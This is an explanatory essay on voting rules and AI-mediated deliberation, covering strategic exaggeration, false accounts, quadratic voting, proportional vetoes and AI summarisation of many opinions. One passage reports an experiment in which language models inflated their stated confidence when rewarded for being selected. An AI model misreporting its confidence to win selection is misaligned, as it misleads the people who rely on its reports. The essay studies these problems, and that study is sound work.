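### When exaggeration pays

Suppose the 1,000 residents report what late opening is worth to them, from −100 to 100, and the mediator adds up the figures. If everyone is honest, early closing wins by 14,000. But if all 600 music fans report 34 instead of 10, late opening wins. The light sleepers can respond by reporting −100, and the fans by reporting 100. Late opening then wins by 60,000 to 40,000, the same proportions as in the original vote. Because everyone has exaggerated as much as possible, the ratings no longer contain any information about strength of feeling.

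People can benefit from different lies under other rules. If the rule favors whoever is worst off, they can exaggerate how badly off they are. If the rule multiplies everyone's gains over the status quo, they can claim that a proposal they dislike barely benefits them, because one gain close to zero pulls down the whole product.

Rankings leave less room for exaggeration, but they don't prevent strategic voting. In the earlier Borda count, 55 neighbours rank early closing first, soundproofing second and cash last, while 45 rank soundproofing first, cash second and early closing last. Soundproofing wins with 145 points to 110 for early closing. If 36 of the 55 falsely put soundproofing last, early closing wins by 110 to 109. This tactic backfires if the 45 anticipate it and put cash first. Cash then wins with 126 points, although it is the last choice of all 55.

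The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no better rule avoids the problem entirely. Suppose a social choice rule accepts any rankings, always names a single winner and lets at least three proposals win. Then either one person always gets their way, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general version for all significant voting systems that don't involve chance, including those that use ratings. This version also covers private conversations with an AI mediator, if the same conversations always lead to the same decision. Drawing one resident at random and adopting their favourite proposal would remove the reason to lie, but it would ignore how everyone else feels.

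Some methods give nobody a reason to lie, such as majority voting between only two proposals, or choosing the median when preferences are single-peaked. Payments like those in the expected externality mechanism can also discourage exaggeration, if the arbitrator can make people pay.

The theorem doesn't imply that people will often lie successfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that to do so, they would need detailed information about how others will vote and the ability to work out the best response. *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) argues that strategic voting is beneficial on a utilitarian view. For example, a light sleeper who votes for soundproofing because early closing has no chance may help the town reach a good compromise.

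AI agents could make it easier to calculate how to exaggerate, and some exaggerate without detailed instructions. In an experiment in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models reported how confident they were in their answers. When models were rewarded only for being selected, and the most confident model was selected, their reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from zero to one. Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070.

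The same problem arises when developers train an AI on people's feedback. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that under one recent training method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. They also prove that any method under which honesty is always the best strategy can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/*k* of the possible welfare with *k* raters, or a thousandth with a thousand raters.

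Their partial remedy is to take the median of what the raters seem to want on each feature, which under further assumptions makes lying nearly pointless. When five households chose a closing time, the one that wanted 3 am could have asked for 6 am without moving the median from midnight. Exaggerating has little effect because the median doesn't reflect how strongly each household feels. For the same reason, it would have stayed at midnight even if closing later than 10 pm had been ruinous for the household that wanted 10 pm.

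### What one voter can change

A large group makes each person's lie less important, but it does the same to each person's effort to be well informed. The chance of casting the deciding vote, which was one in four with ten coin-tossing voters and one in 1,250 with a million, is about this for *n* of them:

√(2 / (π*n*))

Suppose late opening would cost a light sleeper 600 over a year. Her vote is then worth about 150 to her if ten others vote, 15 if a thousand do and 0.50 if a million do. These figures assume that each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, which is the most favourable case. If each of a thousand others instead has a 60% chance of voting for late opening, the probability of an even split is about one in 29 billion.

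Economists call it rational ignorance when people don't inform themselves because the effort would outweigh the benefit they could expect. But an inflated rating takes no longer to write than an honest one, so as the group grows, ratings can become less well informed without becoming more honest. Many people will still tell the truth out of habit or principle, but a system that adds up ratings gives more influence to those who exaggerate.

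### Blocs and false accounts

As a population grows, people who act together lose much less influence than people who act alone. If a million people vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either side, the typical margin is about 1,000 votes. One additional voter raises their side's chance of winning from 50% to 50.04%, while a bloc of 1,000 raises it to 84% and a bloc of 3,000 to 99.9%.

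Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, show that something similar holds for almost all common voting rules. A bloc starts to affect the outcome when its size is around the square root of the number of voters. That is 10% of a group of a hundred, but only 0.1% of a million. The result assumes that people vote independently and that every option has a real chance of winning. If the town leans 51 to 49, the expected margin among a million voters is 20,000 votes, which a bloc of 1,000 will almost never overcome.

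One person can imitate a bloc by creating false accounts, a tactic called a Sybil attack. A thousand false accounts make up 0.1% of a million participants and could reverse only a nearly tied result. But if only 8,000 accounts take part in the town's online consultation, the same thousand make up 12.5% of them and could overturn a majority of almost 4,000 to 3,000 among the real residents. The size of the town therefore offers little protection if few people respond, and language models make it easy to write a different opinion for every account.

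### Quadratic voting and proof of personhood

Quadratic voting makes people pay more to express stronger preferences. Each person buys votes for or against a proposal, and the price in credits is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and five cost 25.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, explain why the price is quadratic. Once someone has *v* votes, a little more voting power costs about 2*v* per vote. They keep buying until this equals the benefit, which is the value *u* of winning times the influence *q* of one more vote:

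2*v* = *qu*, so *v* = *qu*/2

If *q* is about the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. In the venue case, each music fan might buy one vote and each light sleeper five, and early closing would win by 2,000 to 600. Lalley and Weyl prove that in their model, the expected loss from wrong decisions falls to zero as the group grows. An extreme opponent may sometimes buy enough votes to overturn the result, but the chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of voters.

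If people pay with real money, the rich can afford more votes. Giving everyone the same number of credits avoids this, but the credits must have other uses. Otherwise, in a single vote on the venue, everyone would spend their whole budget, and the result would again be an ordinary majority vote.

A greater weakness is collusion, which *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls the method's most concerning disadvantage. A light sleeper must spend 25 credits to buy five votes alone, but if she and four friends buy one vote each, they spend only 5 in total. Voters can also collude out of self-interest. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two people who care about different projects can each increase their voting power by 41% (a factor of √2) by spending half their budget on the other's project.

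One person can get the same effect alone by using false accounts. Splitting a budget equally among *n* accounts multiplies its votes by √*n*, so 25 credits in 25 accounts buy 25 votes instead of five. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) used data from 50 real votes to estimate the effect in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. At one of these, the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, it estimated that an attacker could win a vote worth $300 million for about $75,000. With a single account, the same money would buy only 1/259 of the votes needed. Charging a fee for each account doesn't solve the problem, because quadrupling the fee only halves the attacker's votes.

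Proof of personhood is a more direct defence. It checks that each account belongs to a different person, for instance with identity documents or biometrics. A town could use its list of registered residents, although this might leave out subtenants who sleep next to the venue. The main weakness of these checks is that they can't show whose wishes a vote expresses. A real person can sell their vote or follow an organiser's instructions, and the friends who share the cost of five votes would all pass the check.

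Even if everyone were verified and voted honestly, quadratic voting would only come closer to choosing the option with the largest net benefit. If late opening cost each of the 400 light sleepers 14 instead of 50, it would win by 6,000 to 5,600, and the light sleepers would lose sleep without compensation.

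## Protecting minorities: sets of statements and proportional vetoes

Even when everyone rates honestly, the statement with the highest average rating can offer a minority nothing it wants. Suppose 1,000 residents rate statements about the venue from 0 to 10. One statement praises late opening without mentioning noise, and 800 residents give it a 9 while 200 give it a 0. Another accepts late opening if the owner soundproofs the building first, and everyone gives it a 7. A mediator that maximises the average would choose the first statement (7.2 against 7), even though a fifth of the residents completely reject it.

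Publishing five statements instead of one does not solve this by itself. If the mediator picks the five with the highest averages, the 800 can fill every place with variations on the same view. Under proportional representation, each group would get places in proportion to its size. With 1,000 people and five statements, any 200 who share a view would have a claim to one statement.

### A claim to one statement in five

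Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, turn this claim into a precise condition for a slate, a small set of statements that represents the range of opinion in a group. Each person *i* has a rating *u*ᵢ(α) for every possible statement α, which measures how fully it captures their view. A slate of *k* statements for *n* people satisfies balanced justified representation if we can match each person to one statement on it, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group *S*, statement α and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

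- *S* has at least *n*/*k* members.
- Every member of *S* rates α at θ or higher.
- Every member of *S* rates their matched statement below θ.

Suppose 200 light sleepers would all rate "Sleep matters more than music" 8 or higher. The mediator may leave that statement out, but it must match at least one of the 200 to a statement that person rates 8 or higher. The condition covers every possible statement, including those nobody has proposed.

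A promise to satisfy one member is weak for a group of exactly 200. It gets stronger as the group grows, because any 200 dissatisfied members would themselves break the condition. Of 300 light sleepers, at most 199 could be dissatisfied, so at least 101 would get a statement they rate 8 or higher.

### How the algorithm builds a slate

The method uses two kinds of query to a language model. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how a particular person would rate a particular statement. In a generative query, the model is given a group and a number *r*, and tries to produce the statement that maximizes the *r*-th highest rating in the group. With *r* = 200, this means maximizing the lowest rating among the 200 people who like the statement most.

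For 1,000 people and five statements, the algorithm works like this:

1. Everyone starts in a pool. The model writes the statement with the highest possible 200th-highest rating in the pool.
2. The mediator adds it to the slate and matches it to the 200 people in the pool who would rate it highest.
3. Those 200 leave the pool, and the process repeats until the slate has five statements.

If the model answers perfectly, the result always satisfies the condition. If 200 light sleepers would all give some statement an 8, then just before the first of them leaves the pool, that statement's 200th-highest rating in the pool is at least 8. The model must then write a statement at least that good, and everyone who leaves in that round, including this light sleeper, rates it 8 or higher. The 200 therefore can't all end up with statements they rate below 8.

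In a smaller example, six neighbours rate statements from 0 to 6, and the slate has three places. For simplicity, only four statements are possible.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eve | Finn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open late without conditions | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Open late with soundproofing (S) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Open late with compensation (C) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
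| Close early (E) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1.8 |

The three statements with the highest averages all favor late opening, and Eve and Finn rate none of them above 1. The algorithm instead compares statements by their second-highest rating, because two people share each place. In the first round, late opening without conditions wins with a 6, and Ana and Ben leave the process. Among the other four, soundproofing wins with a 5, and Carla and Dev leave. Early closing then wins with a 4 from Eve and Finn. If a music fan moved into Finn's flat, Eve would be one person in six, with no claim to a place.

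In a large town, the model can't read what everyone has written before it drafts a statement. Fish and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee the condition if the model reads at most (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*) people at a time, which is 160 in the example with 1,000. But the proof uses contrived preferences, in which any small set of people has a favourite statement that nobody else likes. If preferences have more structure, the model can draft from a random sample whose size grows in proportion to

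*k*⁴ (*d* + log(*k*/δ))

where δ is the accepted risk of failure and *d* measures how complex the preferences are. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements close to their own position, *d* is 4. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so a million residents need no larger sample than a hundred thousand. But ten statements need more than 16 times the sample that five do. The model also still has to predict ratings for everyone in the pool, or about three million predictions for a million people and five statements.

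### Pilots on chatbots and abortion

An earlier version of *Generative Social Choice* reports a pilot from November 2023 on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. A sample of 100 US residents, balanced by age, gender and race, answered questions in their own words and rated six example statements. From these answers, the paper's algorithm and GPT-4 produced five statements. Four included calls for privacy and for users' control over their data, and the fifth was a demand that chatbots stay truthful. Another 100 people then rated the five statements, and Fish and colleagues matched 20 of them to each one. Seventy-five said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly".

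The 93% figure is favourable because people were matched to statements after rating them, in the way that maximised the ratings. The overlap between the four privacy statements also shows that most people agreed on this question, so the pilot hardly tested whether a minority would get its share.

A second pilot, in August 2024, was about abortion. Three of its five statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort but accepted legal abortion in cases of special hardship. Of 100 new participants, 84 said that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. However, when GPT-4o read all the answers and wrote five statements in one go, 78 people gave its slate one of those top two ratings, so the language model, rather than the algorithm, may account for much of the success.

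Fish and colleagues also looked for groups that a statement from the rival slate would have served better. The largest such group had five members when they tested the algorithm's slate and nine when they tested the simple one. A violation would have required a group of 20, though a statement on neither slate might have served a larger group better. For important decisions, they propose that participants also vote on one another's statements, and that a slate stand only if those votes reveal no neglected group.

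### Imperfect answers and a word limit

The guarantee assumes perfect answers, but in the abortion pilot the model's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out how much of the guarantee still holds despite such errors. It also limits the total length of a slate instead of the number of statements. If nine people out of ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would misrepresent the group. The paper's version of the condition reserves 90% of the words for the majority's view.

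Each person in effect controls an equal share of the words. With 100 people and 200 words, each share is two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. The algorithm first looks for statements that enough people would give the top rating, trying every length their combined shares allow, and then gradually accepts lower ratings.

Suppose predicted ratings are wrong by at most β. The model's statements may also win only a fraction γ of the supporters they could have had, please them by up to δ less than intended, and compete only with texts up to a fraction μ of the allowed length. The condition then still holds for groups that are 1/(γμ) times as large, with ratings lowered by

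2β + δ

If β is 1, δ is 0, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, a group needs 278 members instead of 200, and the light sleepers who could have had an 8 are guaranteed only a 6. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the loss of 2β + δ, so the only remedy is a model that predicts people's views more accurately.

Boehmer and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates were short, with two words per reviewer and four per resident. In all four cases, the method's slates had a higher average rating than those of four simpler methods. The researchers then checked 100 alternative statements per case to see whether a large enough group would have been better off with each one. This was true of 5% to 19% of the alternatives, compared with 13% to 68% for the simpler methods.

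No human rated these slates. GPT-4o wrote them and, with different instructions, judged them. Its predictions under the two sets of instructions correlated only weakly, which makes the judging more independent of the writing but also means that at least one set of predictions was often wrong about people.

### A veto in proportion to size

The slate for the six neighbours recommends opening late without conditions, opening late with soundproofing and closing early. The venue can't do all three. An arbitrator who reads the slate would learn that a third of the neighbours want early closing, which is useful, but would still have to choose a closing time. Boehmer and colleagues intend their method to inform decisions rather than make them.

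When there can be only one outcome, a minority can't have its own, but it can have the power to rule some out. In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed to match this power to a group's size. As *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) puts the principle, a fraction α of the voters should be able to veto a fraction α of the options. With *n* voters and *m* options, a group *T* can veto

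*v*(*T*) = ⌈*m*|*T*|/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where |*T*| is the number of members and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The group blocks an option if all its members prefer the same *m* − *v*(*T*) others to it. With ten proposals and 1,000 voters, 301 light sleepers can block a proposal if they agree on seven better ones. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option, as *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) recounts. A lone holdout, who can stop everything when all must agree, can block none of the ten.

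A simple procedure finds an option in the core. The mediator lists one more proposal than there are voters, and each voter in turn strikes out the remaining proposal they like least. The last one left wins. With 1,000 voters and 1,001 proposals, a group of 300 could block the winner only if they all preferred the same 701 proposals to it. But each of them struck out a proposal they liked less than the winner. Excluding those 300 proposals and the winner leaves only 700 that they could all prefer, so they can't block it.

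Suppose the town has 600 music fans and 400 light sleepers, and everyone writes one proposal. The fans write 600 versions of late opening, and the light sleepers write 400 versions of early closing. If the members of each group agree on their rankings, the fans can block everything outside their top 401, which rules out early closing. The light sleepers can block everything outside their top 601, which contains all 400 early-closing proposals and the 201 late-opening proposals that bother them least, probably those with the best soundproofing. The venue will therefore open late, but under one of those 201 proposals. In a majority vote, the fans could have chosen any version they liked.

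The rule is less helpful when there are few options. In the majority cycle between early closing, soundproofing and compensation, with 300 neighbours in each group, nobody can block any proposal, so all three stay in the core. If one music fan became a light sleeper, early closing would be the only proposal left in the core.

People can also use their vetoes strategically. A light sleeper who expects others to veto a 5 am closing time may save her own veto for 2 am. *Computing the proportional veto core* shows that a voter who judges the core by its worst option can quickly calculate whether a false ranking would help.

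### Common ground among unlimited proposals

Counting options makes little sense if an AI can write as many as it likes. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, therefore replace the number of options with a probability. They suppose that a source such as a language model produces statements at random, and measure a set of statements by the chance that the next one belongs to it. A group *T* blocks a statement if its members all prefer a set of others whose probability is greater than

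1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε

If ε is zero and the source is equally likely to produce each item on a finite list, this is Moulin's rule. With unlimited statements, ε must be positive, because otherwise there may always be a better statement and the core can be empty. A positive ε weakens every group's veto. With ε at 0.1, a group of 30% must agree on more than 80% of the statements instead of 70%, and a group of 10% or less cannot block any statement.

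Chooi and colleagues propose this veto rule as an alternative to the Habermas Machine's Schulze method, which they consider too favourable to majorities. In the Habermas Machine's experiments, minorities influenced the statements, but only on average. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority enjoys the insult and sees the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method picks the insulting one. Under the veto rule, 2% of the voters could block it if ε is small enough.

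Their algorithm draws a random batch of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter to strike out the worst one left, until only one remains. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the batch needs this many statements:

(8/ε²) × log[(32/(ε²δ)) × log(32/(ε²δ))]

The number of statements needed doesn't depend on the population, but it is large. For ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, it is about 10,800, and the first voter would have to find the worst one. An AI could predict the answers, with the same risk of error as before. Protecting groups of just over 1% would take about 1.5 million statements. Chooi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number must grow at least roughly as 1/ε² with any method.

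Much smaller samples were enough in simulations. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds, writing a statement and ranking all 100 statements as each voter. Each method had access to only 20 voters and 20 statements. Chooi and colleagues measured the smallest ε at which no group among all 100 voters could block the chosen statement, so a lower value means better common ground. The table gives the average ε for abortion in percentage points, first for a mixed population and then for an all-conservative one.

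| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Model reads the 20 statements and writes its own | 0.6 | 23.1 |
| Model also reads the voters' rankings | 0.3 | 19.8 |
| Model reads descriptions of the 20 voters instead of the statements | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Random statement | 6.1 | 17.5 |

The veto procedure in this test lets everyone use their vetoes at the same time, so the order of voters doesn't matter. Its low scores are unsurprising, since the test measures the property the procedure is designed to produce. The Schulze method scored 1.1 points with mixed voters, which is many times higher but still small, so the insulting statement is an extreme case. The result for conservative voters, in the right-hand column, is more worrying, because a model that read their statements and looked for common ground did worse than picking one of the statements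 at random.

The veto also depends on where the proposals come from. If an AI writes 900 versions of late opening and 100 of early closing for the town of 600 fans and 400 light sleepers, the light sleepers' top 601 proposals include 501 late openings. They can then block only the 44% of late openings they like least, compared with about two-thirds when every resident wrote one proposal. Chooi and colleagues recommend taking proposals from a source that voters broadly accept, such as statements written from the perspective of randomly chosen residents.

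### The price of protection

A proposal that no group can veto isn't necessarily good. Suppose there are ten proposals, and 900 of 1,000 residents rank soundproofing first and a midnight closing time second, while the other 100 rank midnight closing first. Midnight closing stays in the core because a group that prefers only soundproofing to it would need more than 90% of the voters to block it, and the 900 are exactly 90%. The rankings don't show whether the 900 consider midnight closing nearly as good as soundproofing or far worse.

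*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) uses a measure of this danger called distortion. It treats voters and options as points in a space, where options farther from a voter are worse for that voter. Distortion is the total distance from voters to the chosen option divided by the total distance to the best option, in the worst case consistent with the voters' rankings. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3. For the proportional veto core with *m* options, distortion is 2*m* − 1, which is 19 for ten options and 199 for the 100 statements in the simulations. These are worst cases, and the core at least excludes any option that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

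A town can choose how strongly to protect minorities. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of rules in which an option can withstand more vetoes the more voters rank it in their top *k*. Raising *k* protects smaller groups but increases the distortion, from 3 at *k* = 1 to 9 at *k* = 4 if there are ten options. If the aim is instead to limit how badly any one person fares, the worst-case distortion stays at 3 for every *k*. The rule for *k* = 1 could declare a tie between two options even when every voter preferred the same one, a flaw that Rossi has repaired. Chooi and colleagues suggest another compromise, choosing the option in the core with the highest Borda score.

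### Whether size should matter

Both methods measure a minority's claim by its size, which is easy to check and stops tiny groups from blocking everyone else. But they also give 200 people who dislike the venue's posters the same weight as 200 who can't sleep. In the earlier example, late opening benefited each of 600 fans by 10 and harmed each of 400 light sleepers by 50. Early closing was much better overall, but the proportional veto would still produce some version of late opening.

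*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) proposes weighting people's say by how much they have at stake. The light sleepers would then have 77% of the weight instead of 40%. The paper acknowledges that people may misreport their stakes and that a figure in money can miss dignity or irreversible harm. If stakes are too different to compare, it may be more honest to treat the affected groups separately than to combine their stakes into one number. For the venue, that could mean a separate vote among people whose bedrooms the noise reaches, though someone would have to draw the boundary.

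Even if a group's influence depends only on its size, the two need not be proportional. Suppose each street votes and then sends a delegate to a town meeting. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) recounts how Lionel Penrose showed in 1946 that giving delegates votes in proportion to population would not give citizens equal influence. A person's chance of deciding their street's vote shrinks only with the square root of the street's size, so a street with 100 times as many people should get about ten times the weight. Critics object that this treats votes like independent coin tosses, and the argument fails if whole streets think alike.

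These weights would do little for a single resident whom the noise makes ill. One person is too few to claim one of five statements or veto one of ten proposals, and the stakes of a million others could outweigh even a generous estimate of hers. Protecting her anyway would require a right that no vote may override.

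## Reducing many thousands of opinions to something usable

Such a right would help the resident whom the noise makes ill only if the arbitrator knew about her. She may have explained her situation in one of a million 200-word comments, which would take a full-time reader more than six years to read. The arbitrator could instead read a random sample, have an AI merge the opinions of small groups level by level, or have an AI read everything at once.

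### What a random sample shows and misses

Suppose the arbitrator wants to know what share of residents favour late opening. If the true share is *p* and *n* randomly chosen residents answer, the result will be wrong by no more than this amount in 95 of 100 such samples:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly split, and even then a sample of about 1,070 people reduces it to three percentage points. The formula doesn't include population size. A small town needs a slightly smaller sample because the sample makes up a noticeable part of the town. A population of ten thousand requires 964 people, compared with 1,066 for a million.

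The margin of error is much wider for small groups within the sample. If 5% of residents live on the street nearest the venue, the sample will include about 54 of them, and the margin for their views alone is 13 points.

A sample is worse still at finding facts that few people know. Suppose one resident in 10,000 knows that an old ventilation shaft connects the venue's basement to the flats next door, so soundproofing the walls wouldn't stop the bass. The chance that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one of these residents is

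1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

To raise this to 95%, the arbitrator would need to hear from about 30,000 people. Leaving out a view held by only 0.01% of people would not change an opinion poll's result, but the shaft could make the whole soundproofing plan useless, however few people know about it.

The three-point margin also holds only if the people who answer are a random selection. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the term "microcosm hypothesis" for the idea that a small sample can stand for everyone. They note that only about 8% to 13% of people typically accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly. If a town is evenly split on late opening, but 13% of opponents accept and only 8% of supporters do, opponents will make up 62% of the assembly, however many people are invited.

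### Merging small groups level by level

Tessler and colleagues propose a way to include everyone while keeping each step small enough for a person to check. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine helps each table agree on a statement, much as it did with the small groups in its experiments. It then treats each set of ten table statements as if they were ten people's opinions and merges them into a cluster statement. Finally, it merges the ten cluster statements into one. This takes 111 statements, none of which draws on more than ten texts. A million people would need six levels and 111,111 statements.

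This method, hierarchical aggregation, is still only a proposal. Some evidence supports starting with small groups. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) cites earlier findings that averaging the joint estimates of small discussion groups is more accurate than averaging individual estimates. But these findings apply to questions with a correct answer, such as how much a soundproof wall costs. When people disagree about what the town should do, merging opinions level by level can distort the result.

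In the worst case, each statement follows the majority of its ten sources. Six people can then decide a table's statement, six tables can decide a cluster's, and six clusters can decide the final one. So 216 residents, if seated in the right places, can prevail over the other 784.

| People | Levels | Fewest who can carry the result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 60% |
| 100 | 2 | 36 | 36% |
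| 1,000 | 3 | 216 | 21.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 46,656 | 4.7% |

Elections by district have the same weakness. When districts elect representatives who then vote, about a quarter of voters can be enough to win, because a party needs only half the voters in half the districts. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) shows that with groups of three at every level, a win can take as few as *n*^0.63 out of *n* voters, which is 4,096 people out of 531,441, or less than 1%. Such a system still treats voters equally in the sense that every seat has the same role. The paper proves that under any rule with this property, a winning group must have at least √*n* members, or 1,000 out of a million.

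### Why seating matters

If a computer assigns the seats at random, 216 supporters of early closing will average about two per table. They will have a majority at about one table in 100, but they need majorities at 36 tables in the right clusters. The chance of that is about one in 10^125.

Random seating gives a narrow majority less protection. Suppose 520 residents favour late opening and 480 favour early closing, and a coin toss settles any ties. Early closing would win in nearly one in five random seatings. With 550 against 450, it would still win about 1% of the time. In both cases, late opening would always win a direct count of all 1,000 opinions.

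If people choose their own tables, a campaign can create the arrangement that chance almost never produces. It has to send exactly six supporters to each of 36 tables, which is easy to organise in a group chat. If the 216 sat together instead, they would fill about 22 tables and waste most of their numbers. The same tactic is called gerrymandering when it is used to draw electoral districts.

At the second level, grouping the tables into clusters at random would also help. Even if the campaign won its 36 tables, its chance of carrying six clusters would be about one in 100 billion. It would need about 50 tables, or 300 supporters, for an even chance. Random seating at the first level is safer, since it prevents the campaign from choosing where its supporters sit.

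These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the Habermas Machine's first statements gave minorities about as much weight as their share of the group. But small losses add up over several levels. Unlike sampling, this method is certain to include a resident who knows about the ventilation shaft, but the fact reaches the final statement only if every merger keeps it. If each of six levels has an 80% chance of keeping it, it reaches the final statement 26% of the time. At 50%, it does so less than 2% of the time. To beat the sample's 9.5%, each level needs at least a 68% chance of keeping it.

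Random seating can also hide how common a view is. If 100 of the 1,000 residents work night shifts, the average table will have one of them, and a problem they share might appear in 100 statements as one person's special case. Including a count of how many people raised each point with each table's statement could avoid this.

### Reading everything at once

A system that reads all the opinions together could detect that 100 people had mentioned night shifts. A thousand opinions of 200 words each come to roughly 270,000 tokens, which the largest current models can take in at once, though that doesn't guarantee they will combine the opinions well.

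*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with long lists of short texts. Models had to work out which category each text belonged to, then answer questions such as which category was most common or how many texts certain users had written. Each text was easy to categorize on its own, but most models scored below 50% on lists of 128,000 tokens, less than half the length of the 1,000 opinions. Telling the models the category of every text raised their scores by only 1 to 11 points, so their main difficulty was finding and counting the relevant texts.

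Some models left many questions unanswered. On lists of about 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and got about half of those right. On 45% of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro used up its reasoning allowance before it could answer. An arbitrator would notice a missing answer more easily than a wrong count.

Other tests suggest that long inputs cause more trouble when the answer depends on many documents. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the accuracy of the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on such questions fell from 87% with 32,000 tokens of documents to 20% with 200,000. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test about full-length novels, most models also did worse on longer books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro remained steady. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that leading models had still not mastered the Oolong test by October 2026,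 though they had largely mastered an older test of long inputs.

Splitting the reading among many agents improves accuracy considerably. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) had one AI agent write a program that divided the texts among other agents and combined their answers. With GPT-5, this method scored 81% on a sample of Oolong's questions, compared with 59% when the model received everything at once. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 90%, and still 77% on inputs of four million tokens. Questions that asked for a number remained harder, and the method scored 69% on them with GPT-5, even with partial credit for near misses.

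If the arbitrator wants to know how many residents asked for soundproofing, a model should read each comment separately and ordinary software should do the counting. This can work for any number of comments and can find a fact that only one person mentions. The categories still require judgement. Someone who writes "I don't mind the music if they fix the wall" could count as a supporter of late opening, an opponent of the current plan or neither. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of how AI sorts public comments, warns that such categories can contain contested value choices that accuracy scores don't reveal.

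### Opinions that go missing

A summary is harder to check than a count because there is no single correct summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared summaries by 18 models. For each of ten questions, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, and the models summarised between 10 and 300 of these at a time. Another 4,500 people rated some of the summaries, and the researchers used these ratings to train a small model that estimated how well each summary represented each opinion.

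Average scores rose as summaries drew on more opinions, but stopped improving at about 100 opinions, perhaps partly because the additional ones repeated earlier ones.

More worryingly, the summaries were less representative of people who said they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. The researchers tested this with 1,000 new opinions on two of the questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, these people's representation scores were up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 lower for one about how AI had changed people's lives. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The scoring model's ratings matched human ratings only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

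The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as one from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Summaries represented these opinions less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Fewer than 10% of the people in the two minority groups belonged to both. People with something unusual to say often don't realise it's unusual, so an arbitrator can't rely on the resident who knows about the ventilation shaft to point out that few others know about it.

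The opposite error is to include opinions that nobody expressed, which Tessler and colleagues call "hallucinated opinions". One way to measure this error is to make the AI quote its sources. In *Traceable by Design* (2026), Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues did this with 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on consumer protection. Their system had to support every topic it identified with an exact quotation. Ordinary text-matching software found 99.1% of the 20,951 quotations in the original responses, leaving about 190 without a match, some of which the model may have invented. Such inventions would be much harder to find in a summary without quotations.

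### Which objections about scale still hold

Revel and Pénigaud argued in 2025 that AI systems for finding collective opinion are hard to scale, even though scale is a main reason to use them. They had four concerns:

- The Habermas Machine worked with groups of about five, and training a separate model to predict each participant's preferences would be impractical for a large population.
- In the experiments behind *Generative Social Choice*, the language model handled at most 20 people at a time because of its limited context window, the amount of text it can read at once.
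- Nobody knew whether a model could process thousands of statements together or would have to do it in stages.
- Nobody knew how the quality of a summary changes as the amount of text grows.

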